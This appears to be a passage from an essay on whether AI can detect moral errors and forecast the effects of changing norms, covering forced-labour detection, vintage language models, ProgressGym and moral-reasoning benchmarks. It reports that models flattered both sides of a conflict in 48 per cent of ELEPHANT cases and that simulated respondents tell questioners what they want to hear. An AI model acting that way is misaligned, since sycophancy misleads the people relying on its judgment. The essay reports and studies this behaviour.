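The certified vessels were all trawlers, so nobody knows how often the model wrongly flags other boats. If it flags 2 per cent of innocent vessels across all fleets, about 30 per cent of the records involve forced labour. If it flags 25 per cent of innocent vessels, the figure is below 5 per cent. The model is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common forced labour is, but it is a reasonable guide to which boats to inspect first, which is how Joo and colleagues want officials to use it.

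In Global Fishing Watch's *In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, Joo says the latest version is right about more than 90 per cent of both the reported and the certified vessels, but detects only patterns like those it learned from. Global Fishing Watch's *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* explains that the organisation now also publishes how closely each vessel is linked, through meetings at sea, to vessels reported for forced labour. But Joo says there are almost no labour inspections in fishing. McDonald and colleagues found that 13 of 23 tracked vessels with reported forced labour were still operating in 2018. Better detection won't free many crews while officials do so little about the vessels they already know of.

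Researchers have also searched for forced labour on land by mapping the brick kilns of South Asia, where debt traps many workers. *Tiny-Inception-ResNet-v2* (2019) called this mapping an essential step towards ending slavery in the region. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) reports that another team had located over 7,000 kilns in Bangladesh alone. For *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.3 million satellite images from around Lahore, Delhi, Kathmandu, Gazipur and Kabul. On average, 79 per cent of the classifications made by their own model, which also uses the positions of nearby sites, were correct, and it found 79 per cent of real cases.

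That figure is for finding kilns, and a kiln with fairly paid workers looks much the same from above as one where workers are held by debt. If half the kilns in an area used forced labour, only about 40 per cent of such a model's alerts would identify a kiln that used it. *Space to Policy* (2024) uses satellite maps to monitor whether kilns comply with regulations. Maps are better suited to this than to detecting forced labour, because they can show that a kiln stands too close to a school but not whether its workers are free to leave.

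### Knee pain that X-ray grades missed

Black patients with arthritic knees tend to report more pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Emma Pierson and colleagues, 2021) tests another explanation, that the standard grade misses some of the damage.

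Researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from an X-ray, rather than copy the doctors' grades. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the data comprised 25,049 observations of 2,877 people for training and 11,320 of another 1,295 people for validation. The standard grade accounted for 9 per cent of the gap in pain between Black and other patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the grading system, which doctors had developed decades earlier in white British populations, did not count.

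*Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61 per cent better than traditional measures. The result is still modest, because the network explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 per cent for traditional measures. More than half of the racial gap also remained unexplained. The study changed nobody's treatment, but it gave surgeons a reason not to refuse a knee replacement just because the standard grade is low.

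The choice of what a model predicts can also hide harm. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions an algorithm for allocating healthcare that disadvantaged Black patients because it relied on costs. Healthcare providers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so an algorithm that used spending to measure need rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Pierson and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by relying on patients' own reports of pain.

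### What animal calls can tell us

Pigs can't tell researchers how they feel, so researchers label their calls by the situation in which they were made. *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter* (Briefer and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, in situations ranging from suckling to castration. A neural network distinguished calls made in good situations from those made in bad ones with 92 per cent accuracy. *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations* (Lefèvre and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to seven hoofed species and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

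These results would not convince someone who doubts that pigs feel anything. The researchers decided beforehand that castration was bad for the pig and suckling was good, and a computer could just as easily learn to tell a smoke alarm from a doorbell, though neither feels anything. The method is much more useful to people who already accept that pigs suffer, because it could show how often pigs suffer on a particular farm.

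Experiments that let animals choose give better evidence that they feel pain. *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury et al., 2000) reports that lame birds ate more of the feed containing a painkiller than healthy birds did. This is hard to explain if their legs didn't hurt, though a determined sceptic could say that the birds had learned to prefer the feed without feeling anything.

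Research on communication bears less directly on moral status. Michael Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, trained a model on 469 elephant calls. The model correctly identified the elephant being addressed in 27.5 per cent of calls, compared with about 8 per cent for meaningless data. When the researchers played recordings to 17 elephants, they responded more strongly to calls originally addressed to them. This suggests that elephants recognise each other as individuals, which may make it worse to separate them. But animals can feel pain without having names, as newborn babies can. Detectors that rely on calls would also do little for fish, which people kill in far greater numbers than pigs.

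### Harms without a name or a record

People had already identified the harm before each of these searches began. California's lawmakers had condemned racial covenants, for example, and journalists had reported slavery at sea. In 1936 the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, advised its staff that a neighbourhood needed to keep the same "social and racial classes" to remain stable. With the Santa Clara model, the agency could have used the list of covenants to decide where to insure more homes. Finding the covenants would not have shown that they were wrong. Whether an AI system trained on the writings of 1936 could have worked that out is a separate question.

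Even when a harm has a name, a document may describe it in other words. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the covenant study, mentions a Detroit covenant against residents who "would be injurious to the locality". The covenant did not refer to race, but in 1927 Michigan's supreme court agreed that it barred black people. The model might miss such a clause, and the test would probably not reveal the problem, because the team had found many of the labelled pages by searching for racial terms. The 99.4 per cent is therefore the model's detection rate for covenants that people already knew how to recognise.

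An AI system might still find clues to a harm that has no name. Before people had the term "sexual harassment", a company's files might have recorded only that several women left for personal reasons. A system that looked for unusual patterns could have found that most of them had worked for the same manager. A pattern like this is only a reason to ask questions, and someone would still have to talk to the women and take their answers seriously. Medical researchers use a related method called unsupervised clustering, which sorts cases into groups without labels chosen in advance. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh et al., 2026) applies it to knee patients.

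AI may have no pattern to find where there are no records. Joo and colleagues collected 358 reports of forced labour on fishing vessels but could match only 72 to usable tracking data. Many vessels carry no transmitter, and a captain can switch his off to avoid detection. Officials who looked only at a map of flagged vessels might assume that areas with no flagged vessels were safe. Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *New study reveals extent labor abuse and illegal fishing risks* describes a partial remedy, in which researchers asked experts which ports they associated with abuse and combined the answers with ship tracks. This adds information missing from the tracks, but only about ports the experts know.

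Researchers often can't get records that exist. California's deeds are public, but counties must charge for copies, and buying the 7.2 million pages might have cost more than $20 million. The researchers got them only because the county was their partner. Joo and colleagues had to keep their list of certified trawlers confidential, so outsiders can't check the 98 per cent figure. The owners of the care homes, who resisted paying for more night staff, would have had good reason to withhold their logs from an AI system. A law requiring them to give the logs to an inspector might have helped the residents more than a better detector.

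## Whether AI can judge beyond the morals of its training data

A model can find thousands of racial covenants once someone has decided to look for them. To detect an error that nobody has recognised, it would have to reach a conclusion that most of the people who wrote its training texts rejected or never considered. Critics doubt that a language model can do this. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines a super-smart AI in ancient Greece that has learned everything people then knew. Asked how to land on the moon, it replies that the moon is "a god floating in the sky". By the same reasoning, an AI built in 1750 would have defended slavery.

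### How a model acquires its morals

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and the objection applies to both. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, a program adjusts the model slightly to make the token the author actually wrote more likely. If 95 of every 100 passages on whether slavery is just defend it, a well-trained model that starts such a passage will defend slavery about 95 per cent of the time. But it will also have learned what the other five passages contain, because it had to predict those too.

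The second stage turns this predictor into an assistant. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of its answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A common method gives each answer a score *r*, so that the odds of a rater preferring answer A to answer B are e^(r_A − r_B). If nine raters in ten prefer the defence of slavery, those odds are 9 to 1. In the simplest case, training multiplies the model's original odds of giving that defence by 9, so 95 to 5 becomes 855 to 5. The antislavery answer drops from one time in 20 to about one in 170, and becomes rarer still if the developers give the raters' preferences more weight.

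The second stage can therefore suppress opinions that the model learned in the first. *token and taboo*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that in 1850 it would have been taboo in America to say that nothing was wrong with interracial relationships. Companies train models to be harmless by current norms, which may make the models worse at questioning current taboos.

### What an AI could have read in 1750

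Mastroianni's example also suggests a reply. In the fifth century BC the philosopher Anaxagoras taught that the moon was a body like the earth, and the Athenians are said to have prosecuted him for impiety. An AI that had read everything the Greeks wrote still could not have built a rocket, but it would have read his view of the moon.

The texts available in 1750 also included the Golden Rule, Samuel Sewall's pamphlet, Benjamin Lay's 1737 book against slaveholders, and a 1734 account of Ayuba Suleiman Diallo's enslavement in Maryland. The Germantown protest would have been missing because it was still an unpublished manuscript.

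Some of the most useful material was in books that nobody regarded as antislavery tracts. In 1689, the English philosopher John Locke argued that the victors in a just war may enslave the captives who fought against them, because those captives have forfeited their lives. He also argued that a father's wrongdoing does not forfeit his children's freedom. But a 1662 Virginia law had made the children of enslaved mothers slaves, and by 1750 most of the people enslaved there had been born there. On Locke's principles, nobody had a right to own them. Locke had invested in the slave trade himself, and few of his readers drew this conclusion. An AI system that checked the principles in its training data against the practices of the day could have drawn it quickly.

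A planter confronted with the contradiction could have stopped appealing to Locke and turned to the Bible or to claims of racial inferiority. But pointing out the contradiction might still have helped if it forced him to rely on a claim that others could test, such as one about what Africans were able to learn.

The system also could not have simply sided with dissenters. William Law, an English clergyman, argued in 1726 that going to the theatre was a grave sin. He was as earnest as Lay and nearly as unfashionable, so an AI that trusted dissenters in general would have condemned the theatre as well as slavery.

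### Models trained only on old texts

The best test would be to train a model only on text from before 1750 and ask it about slavery. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, calls models trained on text up to a particular date "vintage" models, and imagines going back as far as Roman times. But early text is scarce. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, most of it from the nineteenth century. The text they trained their model on therefore covered abolition and its success, so the model's answers about slavery would reveal little about whether AI can judge beyond the morals of its training data.

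Votes for women, interracial marriage and women's work make better tests for such models, because people were still arguing about them. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete twelve sentences based on old survey questions, giving a verdict and a reason each time. The subjects included married women's paid work, women in high political office and the death penalty, but not slavery or women's suffrage. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

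Models in other languages show the same pattern. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a work of demography and invented its statistics, placing 700,000 foreign Jews in a province that supposedly had 82,000 in all. The prompt invited such material, whereas a neutral opening about news from Warsaw produced a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

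These models are unreliable guides to what people in the past believed. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts on eight of the questions with the oldest available Gallup polls, and most Americans had agreed with talkie on only five. The polls came later than talkie's texts, so some of the mismatch may reflect real changes in opinion. But *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay by a historian who tested talkie, reports that when 100 copies of the model were asked what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. When 70 copies generated descriptions of themselves, nearly all described men, often physicians, journalists or gentlemen. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, pass on a related warning that such models inherit the biases of the archives, which preserve only some people's words. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that a model of old texts may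 not capture how their writers thought. The gap in the archives is a serious problem for detecting moral errors, because most enslaved people published nothing, so a model of 1750 would have learned about slavery mainly from people who had never been enslaved.

Vintage models are therefore evidence that a model absorbs the morals of its texts. They are much weaker evidence against the reply, because they reason too poorly for anyone to expect them to notice what Locke's readers missed. Luo and colleagues report that on an easy school science test, with mostly four-option multiple-choice questions, talkie got 56 per cent right and their own 1913 model got 43 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, got 77 per cent.

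A stronger vintage model would be a fairer test, but researchers would have to keep modern morals out of it. Despite filtering, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues first trained it to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar old books, but then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers. If a successor trained the same way condemned racial segregation, it might have learned to do so from Claude. Luo and colleagues were more careful, allowing their model's training answers to contain only words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

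### Extrapolating moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an AI could learn from history how morals change and then anticipate the next change. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, more than two-thirds of it from a single collection of legal documents. They used this text to retrain two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 for each of nine centuries, producing 18 models that stood in for the people of those centuries. They then used about 5,000 questions about morals and worldviews to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers, so that a computer could measure how similar any two models were.

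The researchers then set three tasks for an AI system that moves through the centuries and learns from the simulated people of each.

- **Follow:** stay close to the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** get close to the values of later centuries without having seen them.
- **Coevolve:** exchange influence with the simulated people, and bring *them* closer to the values of later centuries.

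The simplest method retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. Other methods extrapolate from past trends. If people preferred answer B in one century (−1) and answer A in the next (+1), a straight line through those values gives +3 for the century after that, so the system trains on three copies of the preference for A. A more elaborate method fits a curve to three centuries of preferences and projects it two centuries ahead.

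The table gives the scores for the prediction task, where higher is better. RLHF and DPO are two ways of training a model on preferences. RLHF first builds a separate model to score answers, and DPO doesn't use one. Each score is from the better of two variants.

| Method | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the current century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Extend a straight line | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Extend a curve | 29.5 | 30.1 |

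Extrapolation improved results with RLHF, but a method that made no prediction scored highest overall. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Llama 3 was also trained on the modern internet before it was retrained to simulate people from past centuries, so even the thirteenth-century model had probably seen text about the abolition of slavery. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a modern model retrained on old prose could match its style well enough to convince an automated judge, but not human readers. The nine centuries' models gave very similar answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the answers may instead be similar because retraining left most of Llama's values in place.

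A better simulation wouldn't solve the more basic problem that the scoring treats later values as better. Racial theories became more rigid in Europe and America during the nineteenth century, so a system that predicted this in 1800 and adopted the later values early would have scored well while spreading a moral error sooner. Extrapolation also can't produce a new concept such as sexual harassment, since it only strengthens or weakens preferences between answers already on the questionnaire. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that AI systems that do moral philosophy might overcome it.

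In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and other co-authors studied the danger that had motivated the project. The paper examined how models and users reinforce one another's beliefs, and found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in people's conversations with ChatGPT after some new versions came out.

### How current models judge

Modern models reason far better than talkie, and people often like their moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. A sample of 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This is good evidence that the model could meet its readers' standards, but readers may also approve of advice that shares their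 moral errors. White Virginians in 1750, for example, might have rated a columnist who advised slave owners to be kind just as highly.

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) is a more demanding test. Moral philosophers wrote over 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about its 1,000 scenarios, such as mentioning a particular person's interests or weighing a particular drawback. A model's scores in mathematics and coding did not predict how well it met these criteria, so models might get much better at proving theorems without becoming equally good at ethics.

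Other tests found that a model's verdict could depend on the wording of the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the best outcome, the models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. In a second study with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If the nurse in the care-home example asks such a model whether she should publish the deaths, it may say no, and it may also say no if she asks whether she should keep them to herself.

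A model's verdict could also depend on who was asking. For *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accounts of personal conflicts from each side's point of view. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. Such a model might have left both a slave owner and a man he had whipped feeling vindicated.

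All these faults would make a model worse at detecting moral error. Favouring inaction could lead it to tolerate a bad norm, and a verdict that reverses with the wording or the user is not evidence of anything. But the faults may be fixable. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without the second training stage and concluded that the biases probably came from turning it into a chatbot. The models in these tests are also at least a year old, and newer ones may do better, though they may have new faults. When Yakura and colleagues first gave GPT-5.5 their unfinished sentences, 94 of its 300 answers commented on the question instead of taking a position, and the researchers had to restrict its options to get a verdict.

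### How anyone could check a moral discovery

In mathematics, an AI system can prove something that nobody believed, because people can check a proof without trusting its source. Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, even if the AI learned from mistaken books or tends to flatter its users. Developers can also have a model attempt many problems and reward it only for correct solutions, whereas in ethics they mostly have to rely on people's opinions to decide which answers to reward.

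Lean could also check a moral argument, but only whether its conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose an AI argues that nobody may cause severe suffering for a minor benefit, that pig farming does so, and that pig farming is therefore wrong. This argument is valid, but a farmer can still say that the benefit is not minor, or that the first premise must be false because it rules out pig farming. Mathematicians can rarely reject a theorem this way, because they agreed on the axioms beforehand.

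Researchers can label moral errors for a model themselves, but the model then learns their society's judgments. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, train small models to spot and rewrite toxic or biased replies. They note that a model may refuse a violent remark about immigrants but accept a polite suggestion to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home. Teaching a model to recognise the same hostility in both is useful, but the labels come from present-day people and models. With labels from 1750, the same method might have taught a model to tone down the abolitionist Benjamin Lay's attacks on slavery.

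An AI system could still earn some credibility without an answer key for moral questions. Its conclusion should be new, or at least more than a summary of existing dissent. A model that condemns factory farming today was trained on the work of philosophers who have condemned it since the 1970s. Its argument should start from premises that the norm's defenders accept and facts that others can verify. Ideally, the argument should also yield a prediction, such as that the people a norm restricts will describe a particular harm if asked in private. The same reasoning should not also condemn justified restrictions such as examinations and quarantines. The verdict should stay the same when a different person asks or when the question is reversed. Persuading people should count for little, since Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots both did so using conflicting principles.

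Norms that later generations rejected could provide a partial test of AI's moral judgment. Levine and colleagues mention a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A moral version would give a capable model trained only on text up to the end of a past period a list of that period's norms and ask which are seriously wrong. Suppose later generations rejected ten of 100 listed norms. If the model condemns 17, including eight of those ten, it has done far better than chance, since 17 random guesses would include fewer than two of them on average. If it condemns 80, including all ten, it has mostly shown that it condemns the period's norms indiscriminately.

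Such a test would grade answers by present morality, so it could not reward a model for finding an error that people still make. It would also be easiest to pass where dissenters had already written down the arguments. Still, there would be little reason to think that a model that failed could judge beyond the morals of its time, and if a model passed repeatedly, on different centuries and languages, its criticism of a current norm would deserve serious consideration. That might be enough for an AI moral adviser, but it would be weak support for a handoff, where the system would act on its conclusions about norms that no later generation has judged.

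## Predicting what a change of norms will do

People who accept that a norm is wrong still want to know what will happen once it is gone. In May 1833 Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, asked Parliament to end slavery and called emancipation a "mighty experiment", according to Readex, a publisher of historical archives. Supporters and opponents of emancipation had both predicted its results, and historians can now check those predictions.

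### Sugar after slavery

Many abolitionists predicted that free workers would grow sugar more cheaply than slaves. They could cite Adam Smith, who had argued in 1776 that slave labour is the most expensive kind, because a person who can own nothing has no reason to do more than he must. Drescher (2002) describes in *The mighty experiment* how such arguments from the new social sciences shaped the plan for emancipation. In *The West Indies in 1837*, the abolitionists Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey, who had toured the islands, described the belief in lasting prosperity under slavery as "now so generally exploded". Planters predicted ruin and pointed to Haiti, whose sugar exports had almost vanished since its revolution.

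The abolitionists' forecast failed. In the years after apprenticeship ended in 1838, the British West Indies produced about a third less sugar than in the last decade of slavery, and Jamaica about half as much. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the tariff that protected colonial sugar, and planters had to compete with slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, slave labour was cheaper in this case, and the slave trade from Africa revived to supply it.

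The planters' forecast was more accurate, but only in some colonies. Many estates in Jamaica failed, while Barbados and Antigua soon produced slightly more than before. Statista reports that the total output of the British West Indies grew over most of the nineteenth century. The growth was greatest in what is now Guyana, largely because planters there brought in indentured workers from India.

The planters also blamed emancipation for a decline that had begun long before it. Jamaica exported about 150,000 hogsheads (large barrels) of sugar in 1805, 89,000 in 1834 and 30,000 in 1865. Its exports had been shrinking by about 1.8 per cent a year under slavery. At that rate they would have reached about 51,000 by 1865, so nearly two-thirds of the fall after 1834 might have happened without emancipation. This calculation is crude, because 1805 was an unusually good year and the ban on the slave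 trade caused part of the early decline. But the lower export figures that Sturge and Harvey give for 1807 and 1834 lead to much the same answer.

Sugar output was a poor measure of how the freed people were doing. Many left the plantations to farm small plots, and many women stopped working in the cane fields, so output fell partly because people now had a choice. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) follows 14 sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913. Planters used their power over legislatures, courts and police to make it hard to earn a living off the plantations, which kept wages down. As sugar became less profitable, planters had less to gain from coercion and spent less on it, and wages rose. Barbados kept up its output partly because plantations covered nearly all the land, which left freed people few other ways to live. A forecaster who correctly predicted each island's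 sugar exports could still have been badly wrong about where people would be most free.

The labour disputes Anderson describes also changed how people understood freedom. Forecasters have to specify an outcome in advance, and in 1833 few people in Parliament could have named the outcomes their grandchildren would care about.

The failed forecast did no damage to the moral case against slavery. Even if slaves had grown twice as much sugar as free workers, nobody would have been entitled to own them, and the Germantown Quakers had protested against slavery in 1688 without promising that ending it would be profitable. But abolitionists who relied on the forecast gave their opponents an argument when it failed. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle used the troubles of the sugar islands to argue for forcing black West Indians to work. Forecasts matter much more when the case against a norm rests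 on its effects. Whether long prison sentences are a moral error, for example, depends a good deal on how much crime they prevent.

### Why forecasts of social change go wrong

In 1833, nobody had seen an empire free 800,000 people. The nearest precedent, Haiti, had won its freedom in a long war, and a forecaster with only one unusual case can't tell which of its features matter. Britain also ended slavery in all its sugar colonies at nearly the same time, which left no similar British colony under slavery for comparison. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834, which partly tested gradualism. But Antigua, like Barbados, had little spare land, so its steady output did not show what immediate freedom would have done in Jamaica.

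Effects can also feed back into their causes. Low sugar prices weakened the planters' control over workers and raised wages, and higher wages made sugar even less profitable. Because of this feedback, a small error in predicting prices in the first decade can lead to a large error in predicting wages in the third.

People also respond to the forecasts themselves. Suppose a town trusts a forecaster who announces what share of families will stop binding their daughters' feet. Whatever she announces, 20 per cent of families will stop, and her forecast persuades a further share equal to half the figure she gives. If she announces 20 per cent, 30 per cent stop, and she is wrong. Only a forecast of 40 per cent comes true, because 20 plus half of 40 is 40. If instead every family does what it expects most others to do, a forecast that nobody will stop can come true, and so can a forecast that everybody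 will. A forecaster could then have a perfect record and still be choosing the outcome. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) raises a similar worry about AI forecasts, since some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make them.

Researchers know little about how accurate forecasts are over decades because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, a proper test of a ten-year forecast takes ten years. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. They chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes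 to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with long-range forecasts, but it is hard to know beforehand on which subjects.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think no one can foresee the distant effects of an act. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. About a hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts also change who is born, because they affect who meets whom and when they conceive a child, and the effects multiply for as long as there are people. The foreseeable consequences of an act are then a tiny part of the whole. Lenman considered this a serious objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences.

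Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this ignorance is often harmless. If we have no more reason to expect good distant effects than bad ones, the two possibilities cancel out, and we can go by the effects we foresee. But Greaves thought that some cases are harder, because we may have specific reasons to expect good distant effects and others to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them.

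Major changes of norms are probably hard cases of this kind. Suppose a reform will do 10 units of good that people can foresee, and then, over several centuries, either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 of harm. If *p* is the chance of the good outcome, the expected value of the reform is

10 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*),

which is negative whenever *p* is below 49.5 per cent. At exactly even odds the reform is worth 10. To know whether it is worth anything, someone would have to estimate the odds of an outcome centuries away to within half a percentage point.

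A reformer can answer that keeping the old norm also has distant effects, which are just as hard to foresee. A traditionalist knows more about what the old norm has done so far, and the norm may contain some of the dispersed knowledge that Hayek described, but he can't use either to predict its effects in two hundred years. Cluelessness is therefore no argument for keeping the old norm. It also barely weakens the case against slavery, which rests on what an owner does to the person he owns. It is a bigger problem for anyone who, like Bentham's Bulldog, measures the stakes by adding up welfare across the far future.

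### Six years in the life of a child

Even over a few years, a great deal of data does not guarantee a good forecast. The Fragile Families study followed more than 4,000 American children born around 2000, mostly to unmarried parents. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about these families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers held back part of the data to score the entries, and 160 teams took part. The score was

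*R*² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone),

so that guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is still √0.8, or 89 per cent, of what it would be if the model had guessed the average every time. A simple regression using four variables did almost as well as the winners.

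The teams used the machine learning of 2017, and a modern system might do somewhat better with the same data. It would still have no data on the illness, new teacher or lost job that came after age nine. But the teams were predicting outcomes for individual children, and a society considering a new norm mostly needs to predict averages. Chance events that spoil the prediction for one child largely cancel out over thousands of children, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which.

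### Experiments and simulated people

Language models now predict average effects rather well. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. In such an experiment, some people might read an argument for a policy while others read something neutral, and then everyone gives an opinion. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and used the difference between the average answers as its forecast. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects, including effects still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, and were about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Most such experiments also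 measure opinions within minutes, so they reveal little about what people will think a year later.

Economic trials usually last longer, from months to a few years. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans researchers had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the results. To rule out recall, she used only findings that first became public after a model's training data ended, and gave the models no web access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, a small error by social science standards.

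Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecaster who always guessed the average effect in the other papers. On the scale of the Fragile Families Challenge, that is a score of about 0.4, twice the best score there, although the models had the easier task of predicting averages. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain the true result 80 per cent of the time did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so a government could use the width of a range to judge when to distrust a forecast.

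Vivalt's sample included a study of school phone bans, a rule change that resembles a small change of norms. But the models could be tested only on outcomes that researchers had thought to measure. A model could perfectly forecast the results of a month-long trial of boiled cassava and still miss the paralysis that follows years later. Of the 14,103 questions drawn from the registered plans, 1,459 had a usable answer in the finished papers.

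Other researchers use a model to simulate many different people, whom a planner can question about a proposed reform. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26 per cent better than those of the same model without this training. But Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* warns that simulated people tend to give less varied answers than real ones, may tell the questioner what he wants to hear, and do not generalize well to new settings. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) mentions a study in which models predicted economic field experiments well but had blind spots about gender, ethnicity and norms. A society looking for moral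 errors would most need help on those subjects.

A simulated population can also look realistic and still mispredict the effects of a reform. In 1880, a good simulation of a Chinese county would have reproduced parents' views on foot-binding almost exactly, since nearly everyone practised it. That accuracy would be no evidence that the simulation could predict what the same parents would do once half their neighbours had promised to stop. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones.

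### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems have also caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting events. They are usually compared with *superforecasters*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people, on a scale where giving every event a 50 per cent chance scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. A forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to a series of events that all happened. The best forecasters, human or AI, are therefore much better than guesswork but still far from perfect.

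The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. A second tournament avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

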